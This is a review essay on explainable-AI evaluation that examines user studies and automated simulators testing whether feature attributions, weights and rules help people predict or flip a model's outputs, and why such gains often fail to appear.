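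While the signed bars were visible, the procedure classified all the remaining participants as adding up the attributions. Once the bars were hidden, only 32 to 65 per cent, depending on the dataset, still seemed to add up the attributions they remembered. The others relied on a fixed set of features, as if they had never seen an explanation.

When participants could see importance bars, 37 to 39 per cent added up the scores, 18 to 37 per cent recalled cases that were similar on the highlighted features, and 3 to 7 per cent relied on patterns in the scores. Another 22 to 35 per cent ignored the bars. Participants who added up the scores tended to be the most accurate, and those who ignored the bars tended to be the least accurate.

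People may stop adding up the attributions partly because local attributions change from case to case, which makes them hard to remember. *Incremental XAI* (Bo, Hao and Lim, 2024) tested explanations that give one set of general weights for typical cases and a few adjustments for special ones. Participants recalled these explanations better than local ones and also understood the AI better.

The inferred strategies are less certain than the percentages make them look, because eighteen yes-or-no answers contain little information. A strategy with three adjustable parameters beats guessing on the BIC only if it gives each of the participant's answers a probability of about 64 per cent. Guessing has a BIC of about 25.0, while the average for the fitted strategies was between 25.7 and 26.0 in all three groups. The evidence for any particular strategy must therefore have been weak in many blocks.

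The researchers also compared their strategies with ordinary machine learning models fitted to the same answers. Without a penalty for flexibility, the strategies fitted best in every group. With the penalty, a small neural network did better in the group with signed attributions (a BIC of 21.3 against 25.7, where lower is better), although the paper marks its own model as the best there. The average accuracy of simulated participants closely tracked that of real ones (r = 0.99), but this is a weak test because the researchers had fitted the simulations to those same people.

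Comparing the accuracy of strategies is also partly circular. Adding up the attributions usually gives the AI's answer, so the procedure will tend to classify anyone who predicts the AI well as adding up. The comparison therefore can't show that teaching people to add up would make them more accurate. Testing that would require an experiment in which half the participants are told to add up the attributions.

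### Experiments on simulated participants

The researchers then ran experiments on simulated participants, varying the number of training cases, the number of features and the attribution method. They offer the results as hypotheses to test in studies with people.

When the bars were hidden, simulated participants improved with more training cases and then levelled off. When signed bars were visible, they did as well after one training case as after 13, which is what one would expect if they were reading the answer off the screen.

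Adding features, up to nine, made the simulated participants less accurate when the bars were hidden but more accurate when signed bars were visible. In the apartment study, eight visible weights overloaded people, but they had to multiply each weight by the feature's value, whereas signed attributions only need to be added up. The simulated participants also can't get tired or confused by a longer list of bars, so they can't show whether real people would.

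SHAP and LIME did about equally well in these simulations, though LIME was somewhat less helpful when the bars were signed. A method that uses only the gradient at the input did worst.

### Weights compared with rules

The same team has also studied global explanations. *Rules or Weights?* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) compared the weights of a linear model with the rules of a decision tree, a flowchart that checks one feature at a time against a threshold. The linear model and the tree were both simplified imitations of a small neural network. The study used two such networks, one that rated wines and one that classified mushrooms as edible or poisonous, each from six features.

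The weights display listed a factor for each feature, with a constant at the bottom. It hid the products of the factors and values, and their total, until participants had answered, so they had to do the arithmetic themselves, as in the apartment study. A positive total meant Type 2.

In a think-aloud study with 24 undergraduates, some participants tried to calculate the weighted sum, rounding heavily and skipping features that contributed little. One found the exact calculation too complicated and struggled whenever the total was close to zero. Others remembered whether each factor was positive or negative and judged from the length of a bar whether the value was high or low, without multiplying. People with the decision tree followed its branches. When it was hidden, they tried to recall it, and some remembered the wrong feature or threshold.

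The main study had 340 participants from Prolific, after a comprehension test excluded another 300. One group used weights, one used rules, and a hybrid group saw one or the other at random on each trial. Half of each group's design used simpler explanations (three weights, or a tree two levels deep) and half used fuller ones (six weights, or three levels). The explanations' complexity had no significant effect.

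For forward simulation, each participant predicted the AI's answer on 40 cases, some with the explanation visible and some without, and learned the AI's answer after each one. The researchers chose the cases so that each type made up half of the AI's answers and each explanation matched the AI's answer 90 per cent of the time. A participant who followed either explanation exactly would therefore have scored about 90 per cent.

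Rules helped most while people could see them. Participants with rules correctly predicted 78.7 per cent of the answers on mushrooms when the tree was visible and 63.9 per cent when it was hidden. On wine, the figures were 74.8 and 63.9 per cent. Participants with weights did about equally well either way.

The researchers conclude that people internalise weights more easily than rules, but participants may have hardly used the weights even when they could see them, and learned mainly from the feedback. That seems likely in the mushroom task, where people with visible weights scored only 65.6 per cent, significantly less than people with visible rules and far below the 90 per cent they could have scored by doing the arithmetic. The study had no group without explanations, so we can't tell which interpretation is right or whether either type of explanation helped.

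On the wine task, once the explanations were hidden, participants in the weights group were correct 72.3 per cent of the time, against 63.9 per cent in the rules group (p < .005). The tutorials may have contributed to this difference. The weights tutorial included the example that high vinegar taint usually meant Type 1 unless alcohol or sulphates were also high, which participants could have used as a shortcut for predicting the wine AI. The rules tutorial offered nothing similar, so if the rules group never saw this tip, the comparison was not quite fair.

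Bin Rawshan and colleagues give two reasons why rules did better on mushrooms. The mushroom tree had two fewer endpoints than the wine tree, and mushrooms' features relate less linearly to the answer. The second reason can't depend on how accurate the explanations were on the test cases, because the researchers had set that accuracy at 90 per cent for both. The less linear relationship could still matter to participants who tried to learn from the AI's answers, since a few fixed weights would poorly summarise what they saw.

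### Changing one feature to flip the answer

After the prediction task, the same participants saw 40 more cases with the AI's answers and had to change one feature just enough to reverse each answer. They set the new value with a slider, and saw the explanation in half the cases. This is a manipulation task, which Bin Rawshan and colleagues call counterfactual simulation.

With weights, the ideal edit is easy to calculate. If the total is $\sum_r w_r x_r$, including the constant, then changing feature $j$ by

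$$\Delta x_j = -\frac{\sum_r w_r x_r}{w_j}$$

brings the total to exactly zero, and a slightly larger change reverses the linear model's verdict. A student in the think-aloud study worked this out for a mushroom with a total of 290. The factor for height was 90, so the height had to fall by 290 / 90, or a little over 3, and he considered reducing it by 4. Another student found that even the lowest value on the alcohol slider was not enough, because alcohol's factor was too small.

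Most participants took shortcuts. Some picked the feature they remembered as having the largest influence and changed its value until they thought the prediction would change. Participants who were shown rules moved a feature across a threshold, usually the one at the top of the tree or the last one before the prediction. Others repeated a change they had made on an earlier case, which takes little effort but may not suit the new case.

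On wine, participants with weights flipped 43.6 per cent of the AI's answers, compared with 26.8 per cent for participants with rules (p < .001). On mushrooms, the groups did not differ significantly.

These success rates are lower than the prediction scores, and the researchers conclude that flipping the model's answer is harder than predicting it. But the percentages are not directly comparable. Guessing would score 50 per cent on the prediction task, whereas nobody measured how often moving a slider arbitrarily would flip the answer. Participants also had to make the smallest change they could, and they never learned whether an edit had worked, unlike the people who edited hotel reviews with live feedback.

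Participants told to change a feature "just enough" may flip the explanation's prediction without flipping the neural network's. Each explanation only approximates the network, so the two can have different boundaries between types, and their predictions are most likely to differ just past the explanation's boundary. Suppose the tree separates wines at 11 per cent alcohol. Lowering a wine from 11.5 to 10.9 per cent changes the tree's prediction, but the network's may not change until 10 per cent. The 90 per cent agreement on the original cases doesn't guarantee agreement on the edited ones.

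This could explain much of the poor result for rules on wine. Participants with rules made smaller changes than the others, probably because a threshold gives an exact number to aim for. When simulated participants crossed a threshold of the visible wine tree, they changed the tree's prediction 61 per cent of the time but the network's only 33 per cent of the time. They flipped more predictions when they moved further past the boundary. If real participants behaved similarly, many of them understood the explanation but failed because it described the network inaccurately near the boundary.

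The simulations suggest a second cause, which is lack of effort. The simulated participants chose the strategy $s$ with the highest value

$$V(s) = U(s) - \gamma\, T(s)$$

where $U$ is the chance of success, $T$ is the time the strategy takes and $\gamma$ is the cost of time. With rules, they repeated an earlier change on about 43 per cent of trials, although this was the least successful strategy. Their success rates matched those of real participants less closely for flipping (r = 0.72) than for prediction (r = 0.91), so this explanation is tentative. The flipping task always came second in a session that took 51 minutes on average, and by then real participants had both more knowledge of the AI and more reason to save effort.

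## Language models in place of participants

User studies are slow and expensive, so most test only a few explanation methods on small groups of people. A program that takes the participant's place can make thousands of predictions cheaply. *CoAX* fitted its simulated participants to people's answers, but most of these programs are not modelled on human behaviour.

The weakness of using programs in place of participants is that programs can use information that people can't. In the apartment study, a program could have read the eight weights off the screen and calculated every prediction exactly, yet people who saw the weights did no better than people who didn't. When a program succeeds with an explanation, the explanation contains useful information, but people may be unable to extract it. A program's failure is somewhat more informative, because people are unlikely to find information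 that isn't there. But a program can also fail because it learned badly or lacked background knowledge that people have.

### Student models that learn from attributions

Pruthi and colleagues proposed an early version of this test in 2020. They trained student models to imitate a text classifier, the teacher. One student learned from texts and the teacher's outputs. Another also received the words that an attribution method had selected in each training text. Both students then predicted the teacher's outputs for new texts without attributions, so the attributions could not leak the answers. The students could train on thousands of examples, whereas Hase and Bansal's participants had no more than 32. Using models instead of people was also meant to avoid people's preconceptions about the task.

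A student model needs a rule for using the selected words. One option is to add a penalty during training if the student's attention to the words differs from the explanation:

$$\lambda\,\text{KL}(\alpha_{\text{exp}} \,\|\, \alpha_{\text{student}})$$

Here $\alpha_{\text{exp}}$ is attention spread evenly over the selected words, $\alpha_{\text{student}}$ is the student's own attention, KL measures how much the two differ, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. The other option is to train the student to predict both the selected words and the output.

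The choice of rule can determine whether the same explanations appear to help the student. Pruthi and colleagues first tried both rules on film reviews in which people had marked the important passages and supplied the labels. With 600 training reviews, a student without explanations predicted 75.5 per cent of the labels correctly. The attention penalty raised this to 81.5 per cent, while the second rule left it at 75.2.

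Of the seven attribution methods compared, attention and integrated gradients helped the student models most, and plain gradients and LIME helped least. The rankings were fairly similar across different student models. In the paper's small human test, however, people predicted the classifier slightly worse with attention or LIME than with random words. Chen and colleagues point out that these results differ from those of the student models.

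Later papers have nevertheless cited this work as evidence that student models can replace people. *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* (Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2024) states that automated simulation scores correlate strongly with human studies, and cites only Pruthi and colleagues as support. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) repeats the claim. The human test by Pruthi and colleagues had about ten people per group, too few to establish such a correlation, and its results don't suggest one.

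Sun and colleagues trained their own student models and found that attributions scoring pairs of phrases raised the students' F1, a measure of accuracy, by up to 7.9 points. The students could see the attributions during the test. The choice of words in an attribution can reveal the output, although Sun and colleagues argue that there is no leakage because the attributions contain only words from the input.

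### Screening explanations before a user study

Chen and colleagues designed SimEvals (2022) to help researchers decide which explanations to test on people. Researchers train a program, called an agent, on the same information that participants would see, including the explanations shown during the test, and compare its accuracy across different explanations.

The forward simulation test used income records like those in Hase and Bansal's study. After 1,000 training examples, the agent predicted every output correctly with LIME, 93.7 per cent with Anchor and 88.7 per cent without explanations. The conditions ranked in the same order for Hase and Bansal's participants, who scored 81.9 per cent with LIME, 75.8 per cent with Anchor and 70.7 per cent without explanations.

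This match is weak evidence that agents can predict human results. Three conditions would fall into the same order by chance one time in six, and the human difference between LIME and Anchor could easily be due to chance. The tasks also differed, because the agent saw LIME's weights for the record it had to predict and could learn to add them up, while people in the forward test saw no explanations when predicting.

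Chen and colleagues provide better evidence from an experiment of their own, in which people and agents received the same material. The question was whether a model's output would rise if one of its two features increased. Each item used a different model, trained on a function of the form

$$g(x_1, x_2) = (x_1 - x_1^*)^2 - (x_2 - x_2^*)^2$$

or its negative. The turning points $x_1^*$ and $x_2^*$ varied at random, so the answer for one model was no guide to the next. As $x_2$ increases, the output climbs towards $x_2^*$ and falls after it, or the reverse for the negative version.

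The researchers recruited 20 Mechanical Turk workers for each condition. Workers answered 15 training questions with feedback and 15 test questions without it. The table gives the percentage of correct test answers for three of the four conditions, with 95 per cent margins of error for people.

| Explanation | Agent, 1,000 training examples | People |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.3 | 48.6 ± 5.6 |
| SHAP | 64.9 | 41.4 ± 6.1 |
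| LIME | 99.7 | 69.4 ± 12.4 |

LIME's gain of about 21 points is one of the largest that any attribution method has produced with human participants. The task suits LIME unusually well because a participant only has to check whether its weight is positive. A positive SHAP score, by contrast, is relative to the average, so it doesn't mean that increasing the feature further would raise the output.

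The agent correctly identified LIME as the useful method but greatly overestimated how well people would do with it. Scores varied more in the LIME group than in the others, and Chen and colleagues think many, but not all, of the people in it learned how to use the weights.

In another task, people and agents had to detect whether a model's training data contained a particular error. Both did better with SHAP than with LIME, so the agents' results also predicted that the more useful method would switch. Chen and colleagues still recommend using agents only to choose what to test on people, and they advise researchers to ignore small differences between agents.

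*A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations* (Martin, Chen et al., 2023) compared agents with professional fraud analysts who had taken part in an earlier user study. The task was to spot fraudulent payments with a model's help, not to predict the model. Neither group did clearly better with any of three attribution methods than with the model's score alone. This agreement means little, because both comparisons were too imprecise to detect moderate effects. The analysts' losses from wrong decisions were lowest with the score alone, while the agents' losses were lower with two of the attribution methods. On individual payments, the agents predicted the analysts' decisions no better than the fraud model's score did.

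### Prompting a language model to predict a classifier

A large language model can take the participant's role without special training. Researchers prompt it with instructions, examples and explanations, then ask it to predict another model's output. *ConSim* (2025) used this approach for concept explanations, which use lists of words to describe patterns inside a classifier. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, September 2026) repeated the approach, added attributions, and examined whether the explanations had much influence on the predictions.

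The experiments used classifiers for six collections of text, including film reviews, news articles and short biographies labelled by occupation. Every simulator (the language model doing the predicting) received a task description and the names of the classes. The most basic prompt contained nothing else. A second prompt added 20 texts with the classifier's outputs, and a third also gave LIME's word scores for those texts. The simulator then predicted the classifier's outputs for 20 new texts, which came without explanations.

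Adding LIME to the examples made little difference. Of the four simulators, LIME significantly improved the predictions of Qwen-3.5-9B, significantly worsened those of Llama-3.1-8B, and had no significant effect on those of Gemma-4-12B or Phi-4. Concept explanations produced the largest gains, but these were generally only one to three percentage points for Qwen, Gemma and Phi-4.

LIME was the only attribution method in this comparison, but another method would probably not have changed the result. The researchers chose LIME because it ranked first among ten methods with Qwen. Its average advantage over the others was at most 0.4 points, and none of the differences among the ten was significant.

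### How to score 0.7 without seeing the classifier

The classifier was wrong on half the selected texts, the same precaution that Hase and Bansal took. If $a$ is the share of the classifier's correct outputs that the simulator predicts, and $e$ is the share of its errors that the simulator predicts, the overall score is

$$s = 0.5\,a + 0.5\,e$$

A simulator that always gives the true label has $a = 1$ and $e = 0$, so it scores 0.5. To score 0.7, even a simulator with $a = 1$ must reproduce 40 per cent of the errors, since $(0.7 - 0.5)/0.5 = 0.4$, and one with $a = 0.9$ must reproduce half of them.

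On several datasets, simulators scored above 0.7 with the most basic prompt, which contained no examples, outputs or explanations. They had no information about the classifier, so they must have made many of the classifier's mistakes independently. This could happen if some texts are ambiguous or mislabeled, since two models may read such texts the same way. Balancing correct and incorrect outputs therefore doesn't guarantee that a high score reflects knowledge of the classifier.

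On the IMDB film reviews, the simulators hardly reproduced the classifier's errors. With the basic prompt, each simulator matched the true label more than 90 per cent of the time, but agreement with the classifier was only 45 to 53 per cent under every prompt. The simulators were labelling the reviews independently instead of predicting the classifier's output.

Poché and colleagues suggest that simulators mainly solve the original classification task and that the explanations change few of their answers. Across all the datasets, predictions from any two types of prompt agreed 77 to 90 per cent of the time. Telling the simulator to reproduce the classifier's output "even when you would otherwise disagree" generally lowered its score. Explanations helped most on a dataset of easily confused emotions, such as anger and annoyance, where the simulator's own answers were less useful.

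These results don't show whether the simulators ignored useful explanations or the explanations contained little of use. Poché and colleagues think a shared weakness in the test is more likely, since three kinds of explanation produced similar results, but they don't rule out that the explanations contained little of use. They tested only fairly small language models, with no more than 15 billion parameters, and did not let them reason before answering. Larger models might make better use of the explanations, but they might also be better at solving the original task and so more likely to take the shortcut.

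### Hidden class names create a second shortcut

*ConSim* replaced the class names with labels such as "Class_0" and "Class_1" to try to prevent simulators from solving the task from their own knowledge. Without examples or explanations, a simulator that recognises a surgeon's biography has no information about which label stands for surgeons, so it should do no better than chance.

An explanation can reveal the missing class names. If it links Class_0 to the word "surgeon", the simulator can infer what the label means and go back to judging the biographies itself, without learning anything about how the classifier recognises surgeons or when it makes mistakes.

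Poché and colleagues tested this with an explanation that named the class and nothing else. When the class names were visible, it changed Qwen's score by only 0.2 percentage points compared with no explanation. When the names were hidden, it raised the score by 13.8 points and beat every real concept method. An explanation can therefore rank highest in the hidden-name setting because it best reveals the labels.

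This experiment didn't include LIME, but attributions could cause the same problem. High scores for "teeth" and "dentistry" would make it easy to guess which label means dentist. Replacing the class names inside the explanations wouldn't help, because related words would still reveal the classes. Poché and colleagues recommend that researchers always include the empty explanation for comparison, use several simulators, and choose tasks that a language model can't easily solve from prior knowledge.

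### Attributions compared with a model's own reasoning

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* compared attributions with explanations that language models write about their own answers. Three models answered questions about Wikipedia passages. A judge, GPT-5-mini, received a model's answer to one question and predicted that model's answer to another question about the same passage, first without an explanation of the original answer and then with one. The study used 1,204 pairs of questions.

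The attributions came from MExGen, which uses a version of SHAP to score sentences and words in the passage. A template turned the highest-scoring part into a statement such as "The model mainly relies on the sentence...". The table shows the percentage-point change in how often the judge predicted the exact answer.

| Explanation | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top word | −0.3 | −1.1 | +0.6 |
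| Top sentence | +16.9 | +9.9 | +14.7 |
| Top sentence and word | +8.9 | +8.1 | +8.8 |
| Attribution reworded by a language model | +1.7 | +2.2 | +2.4 |
| Justification written after the answer | +3.2 | +2.8 | +4.5 |
| Reasoning written before the answer | +24.0 | +18.4 | +22.3 |

For Llama, a randomly chosen sentence raised accuracy by only 4.5 points, so the attribution method did select more useful sentences. But the judge may not have seen the passage. The paper's description of the method includes it, while the published prompts contain both questions, the first answer and the explanation, but not the passage. If the judge never saw it, a quoted sentence could have helped by supplying facts needed for the second question.

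The written reasoning seems to have worked in much the same way. In one published example, the second question is when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. The reasoning already contains the statement that the passage doesn't mention this office, which reveals the model's response that the question has no answer. Without the reasoning, the judge predicted that the model would answer 1890.

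The judge also predicted one model's answers from a different model's reasoning. Accuracy still rose by 16 to 23 points, depending on the pair. A model's own reasoning raised accuracy by only about two points more on average. Most of the benefit therefore came from information about the passage and the questions that would have helped predict any competent model's answers.

The size of the gains also depends on the judge. With DeepSeek-R1 as the judge, the top sentence improved predictions of Llama by 3.9 points, compared with 16.9 under the other judge, and the written reasoning improved them by 17.9 points, compared with 24.0. When shown the top sentence, the two judges made the same prediction only 29 per cent of the time.

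A student model's score changed by between −1.0 and +0.2 points when it was trained on the top sentences and tested without them. Training on the written reasoning instead raised the score by 15.3 points for Llama and 3.3 for Mistral. The paper does not establish how closely a judge's predictions resemble those of people.

### Tests with people

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested whether attributions help people predict a large language model's answers, although a limited search of preprints could have missed one. The closest is *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026), by the two researchers who also compared attributions with written reasoning. They tested both people and language model judges, but used the models' own written explanations of their answers instead of attributions. The human evidence on attributions for text models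 still comes from classifiers, such as the BERT model in the hotel review study.

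## Why gains so often fail to appear

Mixed results are normal in this field. Müller (2024) reviewed 68 user studies of image heatmaps from 52 publications in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*. Of the 47 studies that compared heatmaps with no explanation, 55.3 per cent found a benefit in at least one condition or measure, 70.2 per cent found no effect in at least one, and 29.8 per cent found harm. These percentages overlap because a study can report several outcomes.

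Müller also lists the outcomes of each study, so it is possible to count them by task.

| Participants' task | Studies | Some benefit | Some null result | Some harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the model's output | 17 | 11 | 12 | 6 |
| Predict whether the model will be right | 5 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Classify the image themselves, or do other work on it | 15 | 5 | 11 | 5 |

These counts are approximate, since the list gives such outcomes for 49 studies and the text gives them for 47, but only two of the 17 prediction studies recorded a benefit and no other outcome. Both come from Fel's work on CRAFT and used the kinds of task on which Colin and colleagues had found gains, one with a biased classifier and one with similar-looking leaves.

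The counts may overstate how often attributions help. Müller did not exclude weak studies, and only 52.9 per cent of the 68 reported any statistical analysis. About half of the publications were papers about a new method, with a user study added. The few benefits in ordinary image classification came from comparisons with random guessing or randomly chosen image regions, which are easy to beat.

The survey by Rong and colleagues also covers text and tables. Eight of its papers found that explanations improved tested understanding, and seven reported a null, mixed or negative result. Four papers are in both counts. For perceived understanding, the counts were eight and three. These counts leave out a lot of detail. The apartment study is counted as a success because showing two weights helped, but the count omits that showing eight did not. For the hotel reviews, the survey lists the linear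 model's weights as improving manipulation and manipulation of BERT as a non-positive result. Yet the only clear gain after the highlights were removed was for BERT, with the list of cue words.

Little of this research concerns text. The survey lists nine papers that tested forward simulation on tables, nine on images, two on text and one on audio. The two on text are the film review and hotel review studies. The hotel review study is also the only one that tested manipulation of a text classifier.

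### Scores that do not carry over to the next input

A local attribution explains one prediction, but participants in a simulation test usually have to predict a different one. If a feature's influence changes from input to input, they can study the scores and learn nothing useful for the test. This would explain the forest results in *CoAX*, where participants predicted nearly all the answers when signed bars were on the screen but did no better than the control group when the bars were absent. It would also explain why LIME seemed to help less with film reviews than with income records, which all have the same columns.

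Other cases count against the idea that attributions fail because they are local. The apartment model's weights applied to every apartment, but seeing eight of them did not help people. The logistic regression's weights applied to every hotel review, but people who saw them guessed its classifications no better than the control group. A global score is no use to someone who can't apply it. The husky heatmaps were local, but they helped a great deal with new photographs because the network kept relying on the background. A local score can carry over if the model behaves the same way on the next input.

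Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that some attributions can be uninformative even about small changes to the input they explain. Their result covers methods with two properties. A method is *complete* if its scores add up to the output minus a baseline output:

$$\sum_i \phi_i(f, x) = f(x) - f_{\text{baseline}}$$

An attribution method is *linear* if its scores for a weighted sum of two models are the same weighted sum of the models' separate scores. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties. The theorems also assume that the model could be any function in a fairly rich class, a condition neural networks easily meet. Under these assumptions, someone who has only the scores may be unable to do better than random guessing at inferring how the model behaves near the input.

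An invented example with one feature shows how this can happen:

$$f(x) = x, \qquad g(x) = 3x - 2x^2$$

Both functions equal 0 at a baseline of 0 and 1 at an input of 1. Since there is only one feature, its score must be 1 in both cases to satisfy completeness. But if the feature increases to 1.1, $f$ rises to 1.1 and $g$ falls to 0.88. Someone who sees the score and doesn't know which function produced it can only guess the direction of the change.

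This closely fits one of the human experiments. In the SimEvals task with two-feature functions, LIME helped participants judge whether the output would rise as a feature increased, but SHAP did not. The theorems do not apply to LIME because it is not complete.

For the same reason, they can't explain LIME's poor results on film and hotel reviews, or Grad-CAM's on foxes. They don't apply to the apartment study either, because a linear model's weights determine its output everywhere. They are also worst-case results, and a trained network may be much better behaved than $g$. Participants in user studies also see the model's outputs for many inputs, as well as the scores. And the results don't rule out participants reading the output for the explained input off the screen.

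Müller puts more weight on another gap, which is that a heatmap shows only where the important features are. It should therefore help when knowing the location is enough. Eight of the nine studies in which participants looked for a bug or a bias recorded some benefit, although three of the eight relied on interviews or on observing participants at work. Heatmaps did not help people understand why a network confuses two classes that look alike. Colin and colleagues had attributed their null result on foxes to the same gap.

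CRAFT can be used to test that reason because it also shows what a network detects. According to Müller, it was more helpful than plain heatmaps for the biased classifier and for leaves, but did not help with the network's confusion of the two foxes. In the fox case, then, not knowing what the network detects is probably not the only obstacle.

### Answering from one's own beliefs

People who know the subject may answer from their own beliefs and pay little attention to the scores. To study how such beliefs affect decisions, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, asked 26 people to think aloud while making decisions with an AI's help, in one task about salaries and another about texts. Participants saw either feature attributions or two similar training examples with the AI's predictions and the correct answers.

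Participants drew on three kinds of intuition when they overrode the AI. Some stuck to their own firm view of the right answer. Some had views about the features and rejected a prediction when the explanation conflicted with them. Others distrusted the AI in cases they thought it handled badly. Attributions did not improve decisions compared with no AI support, and they made people more likely to follow wrong predictions. With the examples, people did better than either they or the AI did alone. The study was small and exploratory, and 73 per cent of the participants had graduate degrees, but it shows that even people who know machine learning judge attributions by what they already believe.

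The experiment measured how much people relied on an AI, not how well they could simulate it, meaning predict its output. An earlier theoretical paper that Chen and colleagues discuss helps apply the experiment to simulation, because it distinguishes how a model makes decisions from how the decisions should be made. Attributions concern only how the model decides. That is all people need to know to predict the model, but to catch its errors they also need to know how the decisions should be made. In principle, then, attributions are better suited to simulation than to decision support. They will still fail if participants give the answer they think is right when the researcher asked what the model will do.

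The cats and horses study is the clearest case of this substitution. Participants expected the classifier to be correct far more often than it was. The students who predicted how models classified film reviews and incomes relied less on their beliefs, since even before they saw any explanations, they did much better in the forward test than someone who always gave the true label would have.

Beliefs can't explain the failures on unfamiliar material. Most people know little about how to spot a fake hotel review, yet attributions did not clearly help them predict the classifiers' outputs. Participants had no relevant knowledge about the artificial curves, and many still scored near chance with fully correct heatmaps.

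Heatmaps can also correct a mistaken belief about the model. In several studies that Müller reviewed, they helped people predict the model's errors but had no effect, or made their predictions worse, when the model was right. She cites Yang and colleagues' proposal that heatmaps make people realise that a network can fail on an image they find easy.

If so, some null results may hide two opposite effects. Suppose participants predict 80 per cent of a model's correct outputs and 40 per cent of its errors. On a test with equal numbers of each, they score

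$$0.5 \times 80 + 0.5 \times 40 = 60$$

Suppose heatmaps make participants readier to expect errors, so that their accuracy falls from 80 to 70 per cent when the model is right and rises from 40 to 50 per cent when it is wrong. Their score on a balanced test stays at 60 per cent. On an ordinary sample in which the model is right 80 per cent of the time, it would fall from 72 to 66 per cent. Balancing the test items guards against one mistake but can hide this change, unless researchers report accuracy separately for the model's right and wrong outputs.

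### Forgetting, ignoring and misreading the scores

Forgetting is the easiest of these causes to check, because researchers can leave the scores on the screen. The hotel review study suggests that forgetting matters, because most of the benefit of the linear model's highlights disappeared when the highlights were removed, while the short list of cue words had a more lasting effect.

But people also failed when they had nothing to remember. The apartment weights, the heatmaps in the curve study, and the example photographs of cats and horses all stayed on the screen throughout the test. Forgetting can reduce a gain that people had while they could see the scores, but these participants gained little or nothing even with the material in view.

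Some people ignore explanations, as a sizeable minority seem to have done with the importance bars in *CoAX*. Müller found that the quality of heatmaps usually made little difference to performance. In one of her cases, Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020) asked people to estimate the ages of faces, and they did no worse with distorted heatmaps than with normal ones. Perhaps nobody looked at the heatmaps, but Müller's explanation is that people already knew where to look and had trouble turning wrinkles into a number of years, so even a perfect heatmap would not have helped.

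The curve study supports her explanation. Its participants needed to know the location of the peak or valley to do the task, and moving the heatmap to the wrong place removed most of its benefit, so at least some participants were clearly using the heatmap.

Effort may determine who uses an explanation. Chen and colleagues describe research suggesting that people weigh the effort of studying an explanation against simply accepting the AI's answer. In a simulation test, participants have no answer to accept, but they can guess just as easily. Nofshin and colleagues built a limit on mental effort into their simulated participants and found that it reduced the use of complex explanations, a trend they then confirmed with real people. Participants shown eight weights may well ignore them for the same reason.

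It is unclear whether lack of effort is the main reason explanations fail to help. The hotel review study paid people ten cents for each correct guess, and explanations still made no clear difference to the guesses. But ten cents may be too little to motivate more effort, and no study here varied the payment.

Misreading is easier to document. Some participants misread the synthetic heatmaps of trains and buses, and others the importance bars in *CoAX*. Müller describes a more general error from interviews with AI experts, who tended to assume that highlighted features were relevant if the image was classified correctly and irrelevant if it was misclassified.

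None of the studies tested the obvious remedy of teaching people how to use the scores. Such a test would compare a trained group with a group given the same scores and only a brief description. *CoAX* came closest, but it excluded people who failed its comprehension questions instead of comparing them with the rest.

### What the studies were large enough to find

A null result is more informative when its confidence interval is narrow. In Hase and Bansal's study, LIME's effect on predictions for film reviews had an interval from about −8.6 to 10.6 percentage points. For guesses about BERT's verdicts on hotel reviews, the interval was −5.5 to 5.4. Both estimates are close to zero, but the hotel interval is little more than half as wide. Hase and Bansal would have needed about three times as much data to narrow theirs that much. Their interval probably also understates the uncertainty, because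 it is based on so few people.

The hotel review result therefore makes a large average benefit unlikely, while the film review result is compatible with a gain of ten points. Weighting the two results by their precision gives a combined estimate of 0.2 points, with an interval of about −4.5 to 4.9. This assumes that both studies measured the same effect, which is not quite true because the film review figure combines forward and counterfactual tests. The hotel figure averages guesses from the whole session, so it can't exclude a sizeable benefit towards the end.

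Researchers can estimate before a study how large an effect it is likely to detect. Baer and colleagues planned the curve study to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 8.6 points with 50 people in each group. Their figures match the usual formula for a one-sided test at the 5 per cent level:

$$\delta = (1.645 + 0.842)\,\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

Here $\delta$ is the detectable difference, $n$ is the number of people per group, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of individual scores, which they expected to be 17.3 points. The table applies the same formula to the group sizes of other studies.

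| People per group | Detectable difference in points | A study with groups of about this size |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 25 | Synthetic heatmaps of trains and buses |
| 10 | 19 | Film reviews, Pruthi and colleagues |
| 25 | 12 | Hotel reviews |
| 30 | 11 | Huskies, leaves and foxes |
| 50 | 8.6 | Artificial curves |

These figures are only a guide, because scores vary more in some tasks than in others. In the hotel review study, the width of the interval implies a standard deviation of about 10 points, so 25 people per group would probably be enough to detect a difference of about 7 points in the average guess.

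The table does explain why the clear successes are so large. Grad-CAM raised accuracy on huskies and wolves by 21 points, and LIME did about the same for the two-feature functions. Studies of ordinary size can find effects this large but will usually miss a gain of five points. When a small study does find a significant gain, the estimate is likely to be too high. LIME's result on incomes had a margin of 8.83 points, so even if the true gain was four or five points, the result could be significant only if the estimate exceeded 8.83.

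Small samples are enough to explain the uncertain results on film reviews and synthetic heatmaps, but they don't explain the apartment study well. That study had about 250 people in each group and found slightly larger errors when participants could see eight weights. Small samples also don't explain the fox results, where most of the groups with heatmaps scored below the baseline group.

### Whether prediction is the right test

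Forward simulation may be too coarse to detect partial knowledge of a model, even when that knowledge can help people edit its inputs. In the hotel review study, the cue words improved participants' editing but not their guesses, which Rong and colleagues cite as evidence that manipulation can reveal effects that forward simulation misses.

Editing scores made little difference to the conclusions about the standard methods, which weakens the case for using them. Neither LIME nor integrated gradients clearly helped people flip BERT's predictions in the test phase. LIME failed even on this more sensitive measure, so a blunt measure can't be the reason it failed.

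The apartment study supports the same conclusion. It measured errors in dollars, so participants got credit for close predictions, yet showing them eight weights still did not help. Editing scores are worth collecting because manipulation is a separate skill, but they don't change the null results for forward simulation.

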